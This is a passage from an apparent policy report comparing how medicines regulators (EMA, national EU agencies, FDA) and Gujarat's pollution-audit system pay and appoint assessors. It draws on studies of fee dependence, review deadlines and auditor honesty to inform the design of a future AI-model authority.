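- the agency responsible for quality receives nothing.

The weights are the same for every application, so EMA can automate the payments. But they don't reflect the hours spent, so an agency with a short, routine section can be well paid while the one with the difficult section may lose money.

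These teams make starting less risky for a newcomer. An agency that would lose money on a whole application can take only the part it does well, and its staff learn from working with a more experienced lead. The Pink Sheet article *EMA's Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New Drug* reports that about 10% of applications in 2015 involved such teams, and that nearly every eligible country had by then taken part in one. Their use grew between 2020 and 2022, mainly because some agencies had more assessors available than others during the pandemic, according to EMA's *Multinational assessment team concept* (2023).

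Sharing a team between agencies adds capacity when it uses experts who could not have led an assessment alone, such as a good toxicologist at a small agency with no statistician. If each partner could have staffed a full team, sharing adds meetings and produces fewer assessments. Waxenecker and Landberg (2024), who work for the Austrian and Swedish agencies, say in *Views & concerns from Member States* that the teams are necessary but make the work more complex and tie up staff who could have formed full teams.

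Newer EU members now get a large share of new applications, which suggests that sharing has brought in people who were not doing this work before. The evidence is weak, though, because EMA's figures do not separate shared appointments from ordinary ones.

### Reassigning the British files

The United Kingdom had been one of the system's main assessors. When it left the EU, its agencies could no longer act as rapporteurs, and EMA reassigned more than 370 medicines to agencies in other countries. The annual payments for supervising those medicines moved with them. At today's top rates, supervising 370 medicines would bring in between €10 million and €12 million a year, although the rates for many medicines are lower.

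Most of the British experts stayed where they were, so the remaining agencies gained work and income but lost colleagues. Pink Sheet reports that EMA promoted multinational teams as one way to make up for the loss. EMA's workshop report (2024) describes the network's resources as stretched to the limit, first by Brexit and then by the pandemic. The reassignment kept the medicines under supervision but added no capacity. Any added capacity came later, as agencies used the extra income to hire and train people.

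### One rapporteur instead of two

EMA can also get more from its assessors by reducing duplicate work. In March 2025 it began a two-year pilot in which a single rapporteur from its human medicines committee handles each of the less complex biosimilar applications. The aim, according to EMA's *Accelerating and optimising the assessment of medicines*, is to make the best use of the network's expertise without lowering the quality of assessment.

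Companies paid for 98 applications for new human medicines in 2025, 21 of them for biosimilars. Assigning only one rapporteur to each biosimilar would have freed 21 co-rapporteur teams. The pilot will free fewer because it excludes complex cases, but it will still let the same people assess more medicines.

The drawback is the loss of a second opinion. EMA has not yet published results on whether single rapporteurs miss more than two would. The pilot may also remove some of the easier co-rapporteur work that a less experienced agency could train on.

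### What late applications cost the agencies

A company tells EMA when it intends to apply, and EMA's committee appoints the rapporteurs six or seven months before that date. The rapporteurs' agencies then reserve staff, but the application often does not arrive on the planned date.

Austria had 37 appointments for applications due from 2022 or 2023 onwards. Only 38% of those applications arrived on time and 22% were more than 200 days late, according to Waxenecker and Landberg. Sweden did better, receiving 25 of the 33 applications it expected in the year to June 2024 as planned. Companies postponed another seven, all of them more than once. In one case that Waxenecker and Landberg describe, a company confirmed a date in November 2023, postponed it three weeks later, confirmed the new date and then postponed again. The agency had to reassign its assessors both times.

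Staff may still have work during a delay, because the same experts also handle national applications and scientific advice. But several postponed cases can arrive together, and the agency may then have to give one up. Delays changed the rapporteur in between 4% and 8% of appointments a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Ganan Jimenez's *Update on Rapporteur appointments*. A complete replacement typically followed a delay of about 19 months. After shorter delays, averaging nine months, the original agency more often kept the case and formed a multinational team with partners from other countries.

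Agencies can respond to delays by accepting more cases than they could handle if all of them came on time, which risks a backlog, or by holding staff in reserve, which wastes capacity. Waxenecker and Landberg say that delays make agencies reluctant to volunteer for further cases, so the network does less work than it could with the people it has.

Companies can be late because trials overrun or fail, or because regulators sometimes ask for new data shortly before an application is due. At EMA's workshop, one company said the US regulator would accept a trial of its medicine without a control group, while EMA's committee wanted a randomised trial. The company postponed its European application three times.

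Since January 2025, EMA has charged companies that move their date by more than 60 days. In the first year it collected 83 charges totalling €338,100, or about €4,100 each. A delay could cost much more. The rapporteur receives €272,200 for a new active substance, and if a delay wastes even a tenth of the staff time this pays for, the loss is about €27,000. The delay also postpones the agency's income.

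In the second half of 2025, 57% of expected applications arrived on time, up from 48% in the same months of 2023, according to EMA's *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026). EMA credits its efforts to raise the problem of lateness with companies, and the new charge may also have helped. Better punctuality adds usable capacity without anyone having to hire or train an assessor. But companies that postponed for the first time still gave an average of only 51 days' notice, and one gave three days.

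## Who chooses the European rapporteur, and how agencies compete for fees

For an EU-wide authorisation, the company pays for the assessment, but EMA's human medicines committee appoints the rapporteur from among its own members. A company can also seek authorisation in several countries through their national agencies, in which case it chooses the lead agency. Many of the same agencies do both kinds of work, so comparing the two routes helps separate the effect of industry money from the effect of letting the payer choose.

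### How the committee appoints a rapporteur

Each EU government, along with those of Iceland and Norway, nominates one committee member and one alternate, who can also act as rapporteur. The committee can add up to five members for their expertise in a particular field.

The European Medicines Agency's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025) sets out how appointments work. When a company announces an application, committee members who want the case state their interest and propose a team of assessors, which can include people from other countries. The committee's chair chooses the rapporteur after consulting the chairs of any other committees involved.

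The chair has to compare the teams on published criteria. The most important are the team's overall scientific and regulatory competence and the agency's system for checking the quality of its work. The chair also considers whether the team has reviewed similar medicines, whether its members' skills complement each other, and whether it can deliver reports on time. If two teams are equally good, the chair favours the choice that spreads work more evenly. The company's wishes are not among the criteria, and neither is price, because the payment is uniform.

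Punctuality is the only criterion that rewards speed, but it means keeping to the committee's timetable, so an agency gains little by finishing well ahead of it.

The rapporteur and co-rapporteur lead separate teams on a full application and have equal standing despite their titles. When several companies apply to sell copies of the same medicine, the chair tries to assign all the applications to one rapporteur or to a group of three or four, so that the committee treats them consistently.

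If the company asks the committee to re-examine its opinion, a different rapporteur takes over and the committee has at most 60 days, with no clock stops. The committee also reviews disputes about medicines that national agencies have already authorised. For many of these reviews, the chair should if possible avoid choosing a rapporteur from a country that has refused, suspended or restricted the medicine, or that is in court over the same issue. A country that approved the medicine can still lead the review, which tilts the choice slightly in the company's favour.

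Experts must declare their financial and other interests before they do any work for EMA. EMA gives each declaration a risk level and can exclude an expert from a discussion or a vote. EMA says its requirements are stricter for rapporteurs. These checks can reveal an assessor's personal ties to a company, but they are unlikely to reveal that the assessor's agency needs the income.

### Advising a company and then judging its medicine

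Before applying for authorisation, companies often ask EMA for scientific advice on how to design their trials. Two experts, called coordinators, each lead a team that prepares the advice. The same experts could later become rapporteurs for the medicine and judge the results of trials they helped to design.

As European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly investigated complaints about EU bodies, and in July 2017 she opened an inquiry into this practice on her own initiative. Her *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) reports that about two-thirds of medicines had received scientific advice before the company applied. In about 10% of assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had been a coordinator for the same medicine, and in one case each year both had.

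Some areas of medicine have few qualified experts, and EMA defended the overlap by arguing that barring any of them from either role could harm public health. Nearly all the national agencies and companies that responded to the inquiry thought the existing safeguards were adequate. They added that using the same expert in both roles made the assessment more consistent, and that large groups of experts made the final decisions on both the advice and the medicine.

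Many civil society groups and academics disagreed, arguing that an expert who has endorsed a trial's design may be reluctant to say later that it was inadequate, because that would mean admitting a mistake. O'Reilly thought this reluctance natural and noted that the rapporteurs' draft reports could strongly influence the committee's debate. She identified a risk of bias in her decision but did not describe a case in which earlier advice had distorted an assessment.

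EMA also told the inquiry that 15% of companies that had followed its advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. EMA's explanation is that advice leads to better trials. But the same gap could appear if assessors were lenient towards designs they had recommended, or if the companies that follow advice are also better at running trials. It would be more useful to compare advised medicines whose rapporteur had been a coordinator with those whose rapporteur had not, but the first group was small.

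In November 2019, EMA agreed to separate the roles of coordinator and rapporteur as far as possible, and to publish a log of the advice once a medicine is authorised (European Ombudsman, 2019). In February 2025, it added to its written appointment rules that a rapporteur should, in principle, not have been a coordinator for the same product. The chair can make an exception if no other member with comparable or adequate expertise is available, but only for one of the two rapporteurs, so at least one of them has not led the advice.

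The rule applies to the committee member, not the agency, so one member of staff can lead the advice and a colleague can then become rapporteur. The agency would earn money from the same medicine twice, and the colleague may feel some loyalty to the earlier advice. An AI authority would probably need the exception more often than EMA does, because few people outside the developers can do the work, and some of them also advise developers on how to test their models.

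### When the company picks the lead agency

Under the mutual recognition procedure, a company first obtains authorisation in one country, whose agency does the main assessment. The company then asks other countries to accept the result. They can refuse only if they have serious concerns about public health. If the countries cannot agree, EMA's committee can settle the dispute for all of them.

Feick (2002), in *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness*, found that companies began 1,676 of these procedures between 1995 and 2001, and only ten went to arbitration. A company facing an objection usually withdrew its application in the objecting country and sold the medicine elsewhere. In 2000, companies withdrew from at least one country in 30.5% of completed procedures.

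Many of the objections were about matters less serious than safety. In an analysis of six months of cases in 2000, France alone accounted for almost half of the withdrawals, and almost half involved generics. The French agency insisted that a generic have the same official product information as the original, partly because French pharmacists could substitute one for the other. Still, a company could avoid a strict agency by giving up that country's market, and a lenient lead agency's decision would stand in the other countries.

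The EU later added the decentralised procedure for medicines that no country has authorised yet. The company still picks the lead agency, but the other countries comment on the assessment before any country authorises the medicine.

| | EU-wide procedure | Mutual recognition | Decentralised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the lead agency | The chair of EMA's committee | The company | The company |
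| Fee for leading | The same for every agency | Each country sets its own | Each country sets its own |
| Who checks the lead agency's work | Usually a second team, then the whole committee | The countries asked to accept the authorisation | The countries where the company has applied |
| Result | One authorisation for the whole EU | Separate national authorisations | Separate national authorisations |

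Feick describes national agencies as competing to lead assessments and earn the fees. Suppose an agency earns €2 million a year by leading 40 assessments at €50,000 each. If companies find it slow or difficult and take ten cases elsewhere, it loses €500,000, enough to employ five assessors at €100,000 each. It also has less work, but it probably cannot cut its permanent staff as quickly as its income falls. A rapporteur appointed by EMA's committee does not run this risk, because an annoyed company cannot choose a different one next time.

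### The argument that competition favours speed

The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis argued in the late 1990s that this competition could endanger patients. Until the end of 1997, a company could apply separately in each country where it wanted to sell a medicine, so every agency could count on work from its own market. From January 1998, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in more than one EU country had to use a European procedure, in which one or two agencies did the main assessment. Agencies then had to attract work that had previously come to them automatically.

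Abraham and Lewis (1999) argue in *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* that agencies responded by trying to "sell themselves" as the fastest. Companies can easily measure speed, and they value it because each month of earlier approval is another month of sales. The quality of an assessment is much harder to see. An agency that approves an unsafe medicine may not find out for years, and other agencies will share the blame.

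Abraham and Lewis based their article on 42 interviews with regulators and industry staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. At least half of the regulators feared that competition for fees and the harmonisation of safety standards threatened public health, and the Swedish regulators were the most worried. Most industry interviewees expected no harm. Abraham and Lewis could not establish who was right because the procedures were too secretive.

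The regulators' worries carry some weight because their own agencies took part in the system they were criticising. But only some of the 42 interviewees were regulators, and they described fears about new procedures rather than medicines that had harmed anyone.

In *Regulating Medicines in Europe*, Abraham and Lewis extend the argument to the whole system, saying that the drive to approve more medicines faster has taken priority over safety testing and regulators' independence. Abraham repeated the charge in *Making regulation responsive to commercial interests* (2002), published in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and added that agencies had come to depend on industry fees to survive.

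The journal printed three commentaries with the article, and their titles suggest that opinion was divided. The French drug bulletin *La revue Prescrire* contributed "Concern over drug industry's influence on regulatory policy in Europe". The other two were "Much ado about a good thing" and "The freedom of informed choice". As Feick explains, supporters of a more client-friendly regulator believe that faster reviews help patients as well as companies. Whether they are right depends on how much of the extra speed comes from better organisation and how much from less careful checking.

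### What happened when agencies began to live on fees

*The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era* (Davis and Abraham, 2013) describes how British medicines regulation came to depend on fees. Until 1989, fees covered about 60% of its cost and taxes covered the rest. The government then created a new agency that had to fund itself entirely from fees. Companies objected to paying £50,000 for a licence application without a promise of faster decisions. Between 1989 and 1993, the average processing time for a new medicine fell from 154 working days to 67.

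Sweden also set up a new agency and raised its fees on the understanding that reviews would be faster. It more than halved its approval times over the same period. In 1994 Germany replaced its agency with one organised into "business units", and by 1996 it had halved its approval times.

However, faster reviews are not necessarily worse. In the ten years to 1986, applications to the old British regulator rose by 87% while its staff grew by only 9%. If the new fees paid for more assessors, the extra staff could have shortened the queue without reducing the time spent on each medicine. Davis and Abraham themselves suggest that the old regulator was short of resources rather than inefficient.

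In 1993, the Swedish agency agreed to industry requests to stop disclosing when it had rejected an application, which made its decisions harder for outsiders to check. This is better evidence of industry influence than the shorter review times are, because hiring more assessors could explain the faster reviews but would not have required the agency to stop disclosing rejections.

Most of these reforms came before the European procedures of 1995, so they mainly show what happened when governments asked industry to pay for its own regulator. Competition between countries may also have played a part. Feick found that national approval times had been converging since the start of the 1990s and thinks emerging competition between agencies could explain it. But France, which had been very fast, became slower between 1990 and 1995, and Feick suggests it was trying to gain credibility as a regulator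 before the new system began. If so, an agency can also compete by being more careful, at least when other agencies' opinion of it matters.

### Whether the European procedures became lenient

Letting companies choose the lead agency does not seem to have made reviews faster. Feick found that the EU-wide procedure took a median of about 1.2 years, and that mutual recognition, where companies do choose, took four to five months longer. Legal deadlines explained only about one month of the difference.

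One reason is that the agencies the company had not chosen had no particular incentive to hurry. They might even have wanted to show that the lead agency had worked quickly but not well enough. This rivalry would have made a careless assessment riskier for the lead agency. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of fee competition, because the EU-wide procedure handled more innovative medicines, mostly from large companies with experienced regulatory staff.

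Many applications also failed in the EU-wide procedure. According to Davis and Abraham, the share that failed rose from 11% in 1995 to 41% in 1998, and was between 21% and 27% in each of the next three years. Companies usually withdrew applications when they expected to lose, so most failures never became formal refusals. Feick reports 60 withdrawn applications and eight negative opinions from 1995 to 2001.

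A high failure rate could result from weak applications as well as from a strict committee. Feick reports that industry representatives and European regulators generally thought the EU-wide procedure was more demanding than the average national one. They had an interest in defending it, but Abraham and Lewis's 1999 article also contains evidence that mutual checks between countries led to stricter standards. The regulators' fears about competition applied especially to mutual recognition.

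Feick found no sign that either European procedure had approved substantially less safe or less effective medicines than national procedures had. This is weak reassurance, because nobody was systematically tracking medicines after approval in a way that would reveal how good the original decisions were. The data also end in 2001, before the decentralised procedure existed. The evidence gives more reason to worry about companies choosing their assessors than about fees themselves, but it does not show how much harm either has done.

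### How far EMA depends on industry money

Fees provided 28% of EMA's income in 1995, its first year. In 2002, a group of committee members published an open letter calling for a smaller share of industry money, but fees grew to more than 70% of income by the late 2000s. In 2025, EMA received 91.4% of its income from assessing medicines and related charges, and 8.3% from the EU budget.

An individual company has little power over EMA. EU law sets the fees, and the agencies are entitled to payment whether or not the opinion is favourable. Many innovative medicines can reach the European market only through EMA, so their makers cannot turn to a more lenient regulator. EMA also collects fees from so many companies that it does not depend on any one of them. An AI authority with only a handful of developers to charge would be more exposed, because a single developer could leave it well short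 of its budget by delaying its models or keeping them out of the market.

The industry as a whole has more influence. It can lobby lawmakers about fees and procedures, and EMA needs a steady flow of applications to pay for its staff. After the failure rate rose in the late 1990s, EMA encouraged companies to meet its staff before applying. Davis and Abraham think this may have been a response to the failures. Such meetings can prevent wasted applications, but they also bring the regulator and companies closer.

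EMA's main safeguard in an individual case is that several agencies have to agree. The rapporteur and co-rapporteur each make their own assessment, and the European Ombudsman accepted that the committee can and does depart from their views. In the 1990s, EMA changed its standard contract so it could withhold payment if the committee judged a rapporteur's report to be poor. This gave agencies a financial reason to satisfy other experts rather than the company.

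These checks are weaker in practice than on paper. Other members have less time to study an application than the rapporteurs do, so they may not notice what a draft report leaves out. The committee reached 107 of its 123 positive opinions from 1995 to 1999 by consensus, which could reflect real agreement or deference to the people who had read the most. Applications for generics and some biosimilars have no second team.

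A committee vote also guards better against one agency's bias than against a bias all the agencies share. If Denmark's assessors were too lenient with a company, members from other countries could correct them. But most members come from agencies that receive fees, and these agencies all benefit when companies submit more applications and keep more medicines on the market, so none has a financial reason to argue for rules that would reduce the work.

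The pressure is greatest on agencies that have little income besides fees. When EMA opened, fees covered about half the cost of the German regulator and all the cost of the British one. An agency funded entirely by fees has to find other work whenever its EMA appointments fall, and some of that work comes from procedures in which companies choose the lead agency. Its assessors might then be reluctant to become known as difficult, even when they work for EMA, because a company they disappoint could take its next national application to another country. There is no direct evidence that this happens, but EMA's control over its own appointments would not prevent it.

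## User fees and review deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

Until 1992, American taxpayers paid the whole cost of reviewing new medicines. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviews, and FDA used the money to hire staff. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. Researchers have argued since 2008 over whether those deadlines lead FDA to approve drugs that are less safe.

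### How the fees work

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that needs clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* also lists an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved product, up to five fees per application. The full application fee is more than four times what EMA charges for a new active substance. FDA's fee was $100,000 in 1993, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians.

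FDA sets these rates to raise a total amount of revenue. The base for fiscal 2027 is about $1.52 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. FDA has to set the fees so that applications supply 20% of the revenue and annual fees supply 80%. Approving one more drug adds little to FDA's income, because the next year's rates spread the total over one more product. At EMA, by contrast, each approval brings in more money.

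By law, the fees can supplement but not replace the money Congress provides for drug review, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). This sets a minimum for public funding but doesn't require Congress to increase it as fast as fees grow. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that fees covered about half of the $680 million FDA spent on reviewing new drugs in 2008. Fee revenue has more than quadrupled since then. Unless public funding has grown as fast, companies now pay for well over half of the work, though probably still a smaller share than at EMA.

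The Act must be renewed every five years. Before each renewal, FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out FDA's performance goals. Under the first letter, FDA aimed to decide standard applications within 12 months and "priority" applications, for drugs that improve on existing treatments, within six. In 1997 the standard deadline fell to ten months. FDA promises to meet the deadline for 90% of applications, and approvals and refusals both count as decisions.

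A company cannot reclaim its fee if FDA misses a review deadline, but persistent lateness would endanger the fee programme. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the penalty as the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars used to pay staff. As in Europe, lateness is easier to see than a poor decision.

### What the fees bought

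The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Some of that growth may have come before the Act, and not all of the employees were reviewers. But the fee formula includes money for extra positions, and the commitment letter for 2023 to 2027 promised more than 200 new staff, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article that criticises the system.

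Reviews also became much faster. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* gives a median approval time of 29 months in 1987, which fell to 17 months within two years of the Act. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives 33 months for 1991 and 19 for 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business and supports the fees, puts today's medians at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. These figures come from different series, but none suggests that reviews were getting much faster before 1992.

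Staff numbers seem to have affected approval rates independently of the deadlines. In Carpenter and colleagues' statistical model, which controls for the deadlines and the year of application, each additional employee was associated with a monthly approval rate about 0.1% higher. For 500 additional employees, this compounds to a rate roughly 65% higher. The estimate is rough because other things at FDA changed while its staff grew.

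FDA could turn money into reviewers because American universities train many doctors, chemists and statisticians. Frontier AI assessors are much scarcer.

But fees don't protect staff from other government decisions. In April 2025, the US government cut about 3,500 FDA positions, affecting more than one in six employees, including senior drug safety and approval staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*.

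### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

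FDA disputed the results at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, its staff could not replicate the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, said FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Fewer than a third of the drugs in the study's data fell into that window. In July, Carpenter published corrected figures. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said FDA's own records had also omitted some.

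| Version | Approved near the deadline | With a severe safety problem | Approved at other times | With a severe safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 97 drugs | 14% | 216 drugs | 3% |
| July 2008 | 88 drugs | 15% | 226 drugs | 5% |

The correction mainly affected the comparison group, where the number of drugs with problems rose from seven to about 11. Near-deadline drugs were then about three times as likely as comparison drugs to have a problem, down from more than four times. A gap of that size would still rarely arise by chance. If the deadline caused the whole gap, it would account for about nine drugs with problems in 13 years.

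The 2012 study used more data and examined the timing of approvals separately. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, if it was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and 12 times as likely as in month eight. There was no such peak before the Act.

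The results for standard drugs are more informative, because their deadline moved. The table gives the approval rate relative to the same baseline.

| Deadline for standard drugs | Month 10 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (1993–1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months (since 1997) | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 along with the deadline. Companies paid fees in both periods, and the industry helped negotiate both sets of goals, so neither can explain the shift. This is strong evidence that the deadline affects when the FDA approves drugs.

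The evidence that deadlines also make approvals less safe is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from the fee era, controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. But withdrawals are rare, and the study's standard errors imply that the withdrawal figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

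They suspect that the harm comes from rushing at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and about hurrying to finalise drug labels, which tell doctors about doses and dangers. The FDA also sent fewer drugs to its advisory committees before approval after the deadlines began.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 paper, was defending his own agency, but Carpenter's earlier correction shows that errors in the data were a real problem.

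*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) supports Carpenter. Among 222 new medicines that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Medicines that FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

The result for fast reviews, however, supports the sceptics' view. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones, which would cause more problems under any timetable. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that FDA had approved at a similar point in the review before 1992, when it had no deadline. The near-deadline drugs still did worse. But the fees, the deadlines and the negotiated goals all began with the same Act, so this comparison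 cannot show which of them was responsible.

### Rushing without a deadline

Regulators also hurry to meet deadlines that no law or agreement sets. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA issued 15% of its approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In their sample from Europe and Asia, December's share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea.

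The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a wish to spend or justify its budget would not explain a peak in December. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending reviews before the year ends. The drugs approved in these rushes were no more novel than other drugs, but they had more reported side effects, even after accounting for the disease they treat. This suggests that time pressure can lower the quality of a review even when no money depends on the date. However, reported side effects are an imperfect measure because popular drugs attract more reports.

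None of these studies tests whether depending on fees makes FDA more lenient. Nearly all of the safety comparisons are between drugs from the fee era, so a general increase in leniency after 1992 would affect both groups and not show up in the results. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* reports that the share of applications FDA approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Greater leniency could explain the rise, but companies may also have submitted better applications.

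FDA may still be under some financial pressure to meet the deadline, because it needs Congress to renew the fees. A regulator could charge fees without promising a deadline, but companies that pay usually want something in return, as British drug makers did in 1989. AI developers would probably ask for a deadline too, because they compete to release models first. The studies of FDA suggest that reviewers should be able to take more time on a hard case without putting their funding at risk.

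### Industry's part in setting the goals

Three trade associations represented drug makers in the latest negotiations, according to RAPS. FDA's minutes show that the two sides went through the draft letter together, and that the industry proposed changes to the wording, which FDA took away to consider. FDA also meets with patients and other members of the public. Congress has the final say, but FDA and the companies it regulates agree on the package before Congress receives it.

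The agreements have tended to grow. The letter for 2023 to 2027 was 71 pages long, and Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* calls the trend "goal inflation". According to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, the next agreement is the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor, with less hiring.

FDA published that proposal in August 2026, to cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. It keeps the existing review timelines, according to MichBio's *PDUFA VIII*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes several changes to the letter and the fees:

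- FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems that inspectors find at a factory.
- A company would pay half the application fee if its application included an early-stage trial begun in the United States after 1 October 2027.
- Only companies based in the United States could get the small-business waiver.

If Congress keeps the rule that application fees supply 20% of the revenue, other applicants will have to pay for the discount. The discount rewards a company for where it runs a trial, which has nothing to do with the cost of the review.

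Two of the proposals could ease the last-minute rush. One is the three-month extension, although it applies only to factory problems. The other is a commitment to give companies comments on a drug's label one to two months before the deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this commitment. Industry and patients sometimes have the same interest, since a badly written label can harm both.

In other places the letter reflects what companies care about most. An independent contractor would study FDA's first round of reviews to help reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. The study does not aim to find out whether drugs approved just before the deadline are less safe.

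Congress has to pass the renewal before 30 September 2027, or FDA will lose its power to collect the fees. An FDA official said after the November 2026 elections that the results were unlikely to interfere with the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The expiry date gives the industry some leverage, but companies also need FDA to have enough reviewers.

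Researchers do not know how much the industry's participation has changed FDA's decisions. Drug makers have taken part since the fees began, so there is no period of fees and deadlines without them for comparison. Patient groups were also pressing for faster approvals in the early 1990s, and Congress might have set similar deadlines without the industry's participation.

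## Auditors paid from a central fund: the Gujarat experiment

The evidence on medicines cannot isolate the effect of who picks and pays the assessor. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. For two years, about half of 473 industrial plants had to accept an assigned pollution auditor paid from a central fund, while the others went on hiring their own. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

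### Plants that hired their own auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not enough and ordered highly polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board.

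The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

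The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports. They lost in 2010, when the High Court ordered the board to use the data, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### Four changes at half the plants

The trial covered the eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Researchers chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The new system differed in four ways:

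- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when or where they would happen.
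- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. The trial therefore shows how auditors behave when the plants they examine don't pay them, but not whether an industry would agree to pay into such a fund.

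Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. This let the researchers measure how inaccurate the auditors' readings were in both groups.

### How much more honest the reports became

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of plants in that range and the colleges found 14%, so false reporting fell but did not stop.

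Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false reports of compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants with an assigned auditor. The firms had the same expertise in both groups, so the difference must come mostly from the terms on which they worked. This is a reason to worry about AI developers choosing their own evaluators, even when the evaluators are competent.

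### Cleaner plants, but mainly the worst ones

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that helped run the trial, puts the total reduction at 28%.

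The size of the effect depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board was most likely to penalise them severely. The board threatened closure or cut off power less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. More honest AI assessments might therefore achieve little if the authority that receives them cannot delay or restrict a model.

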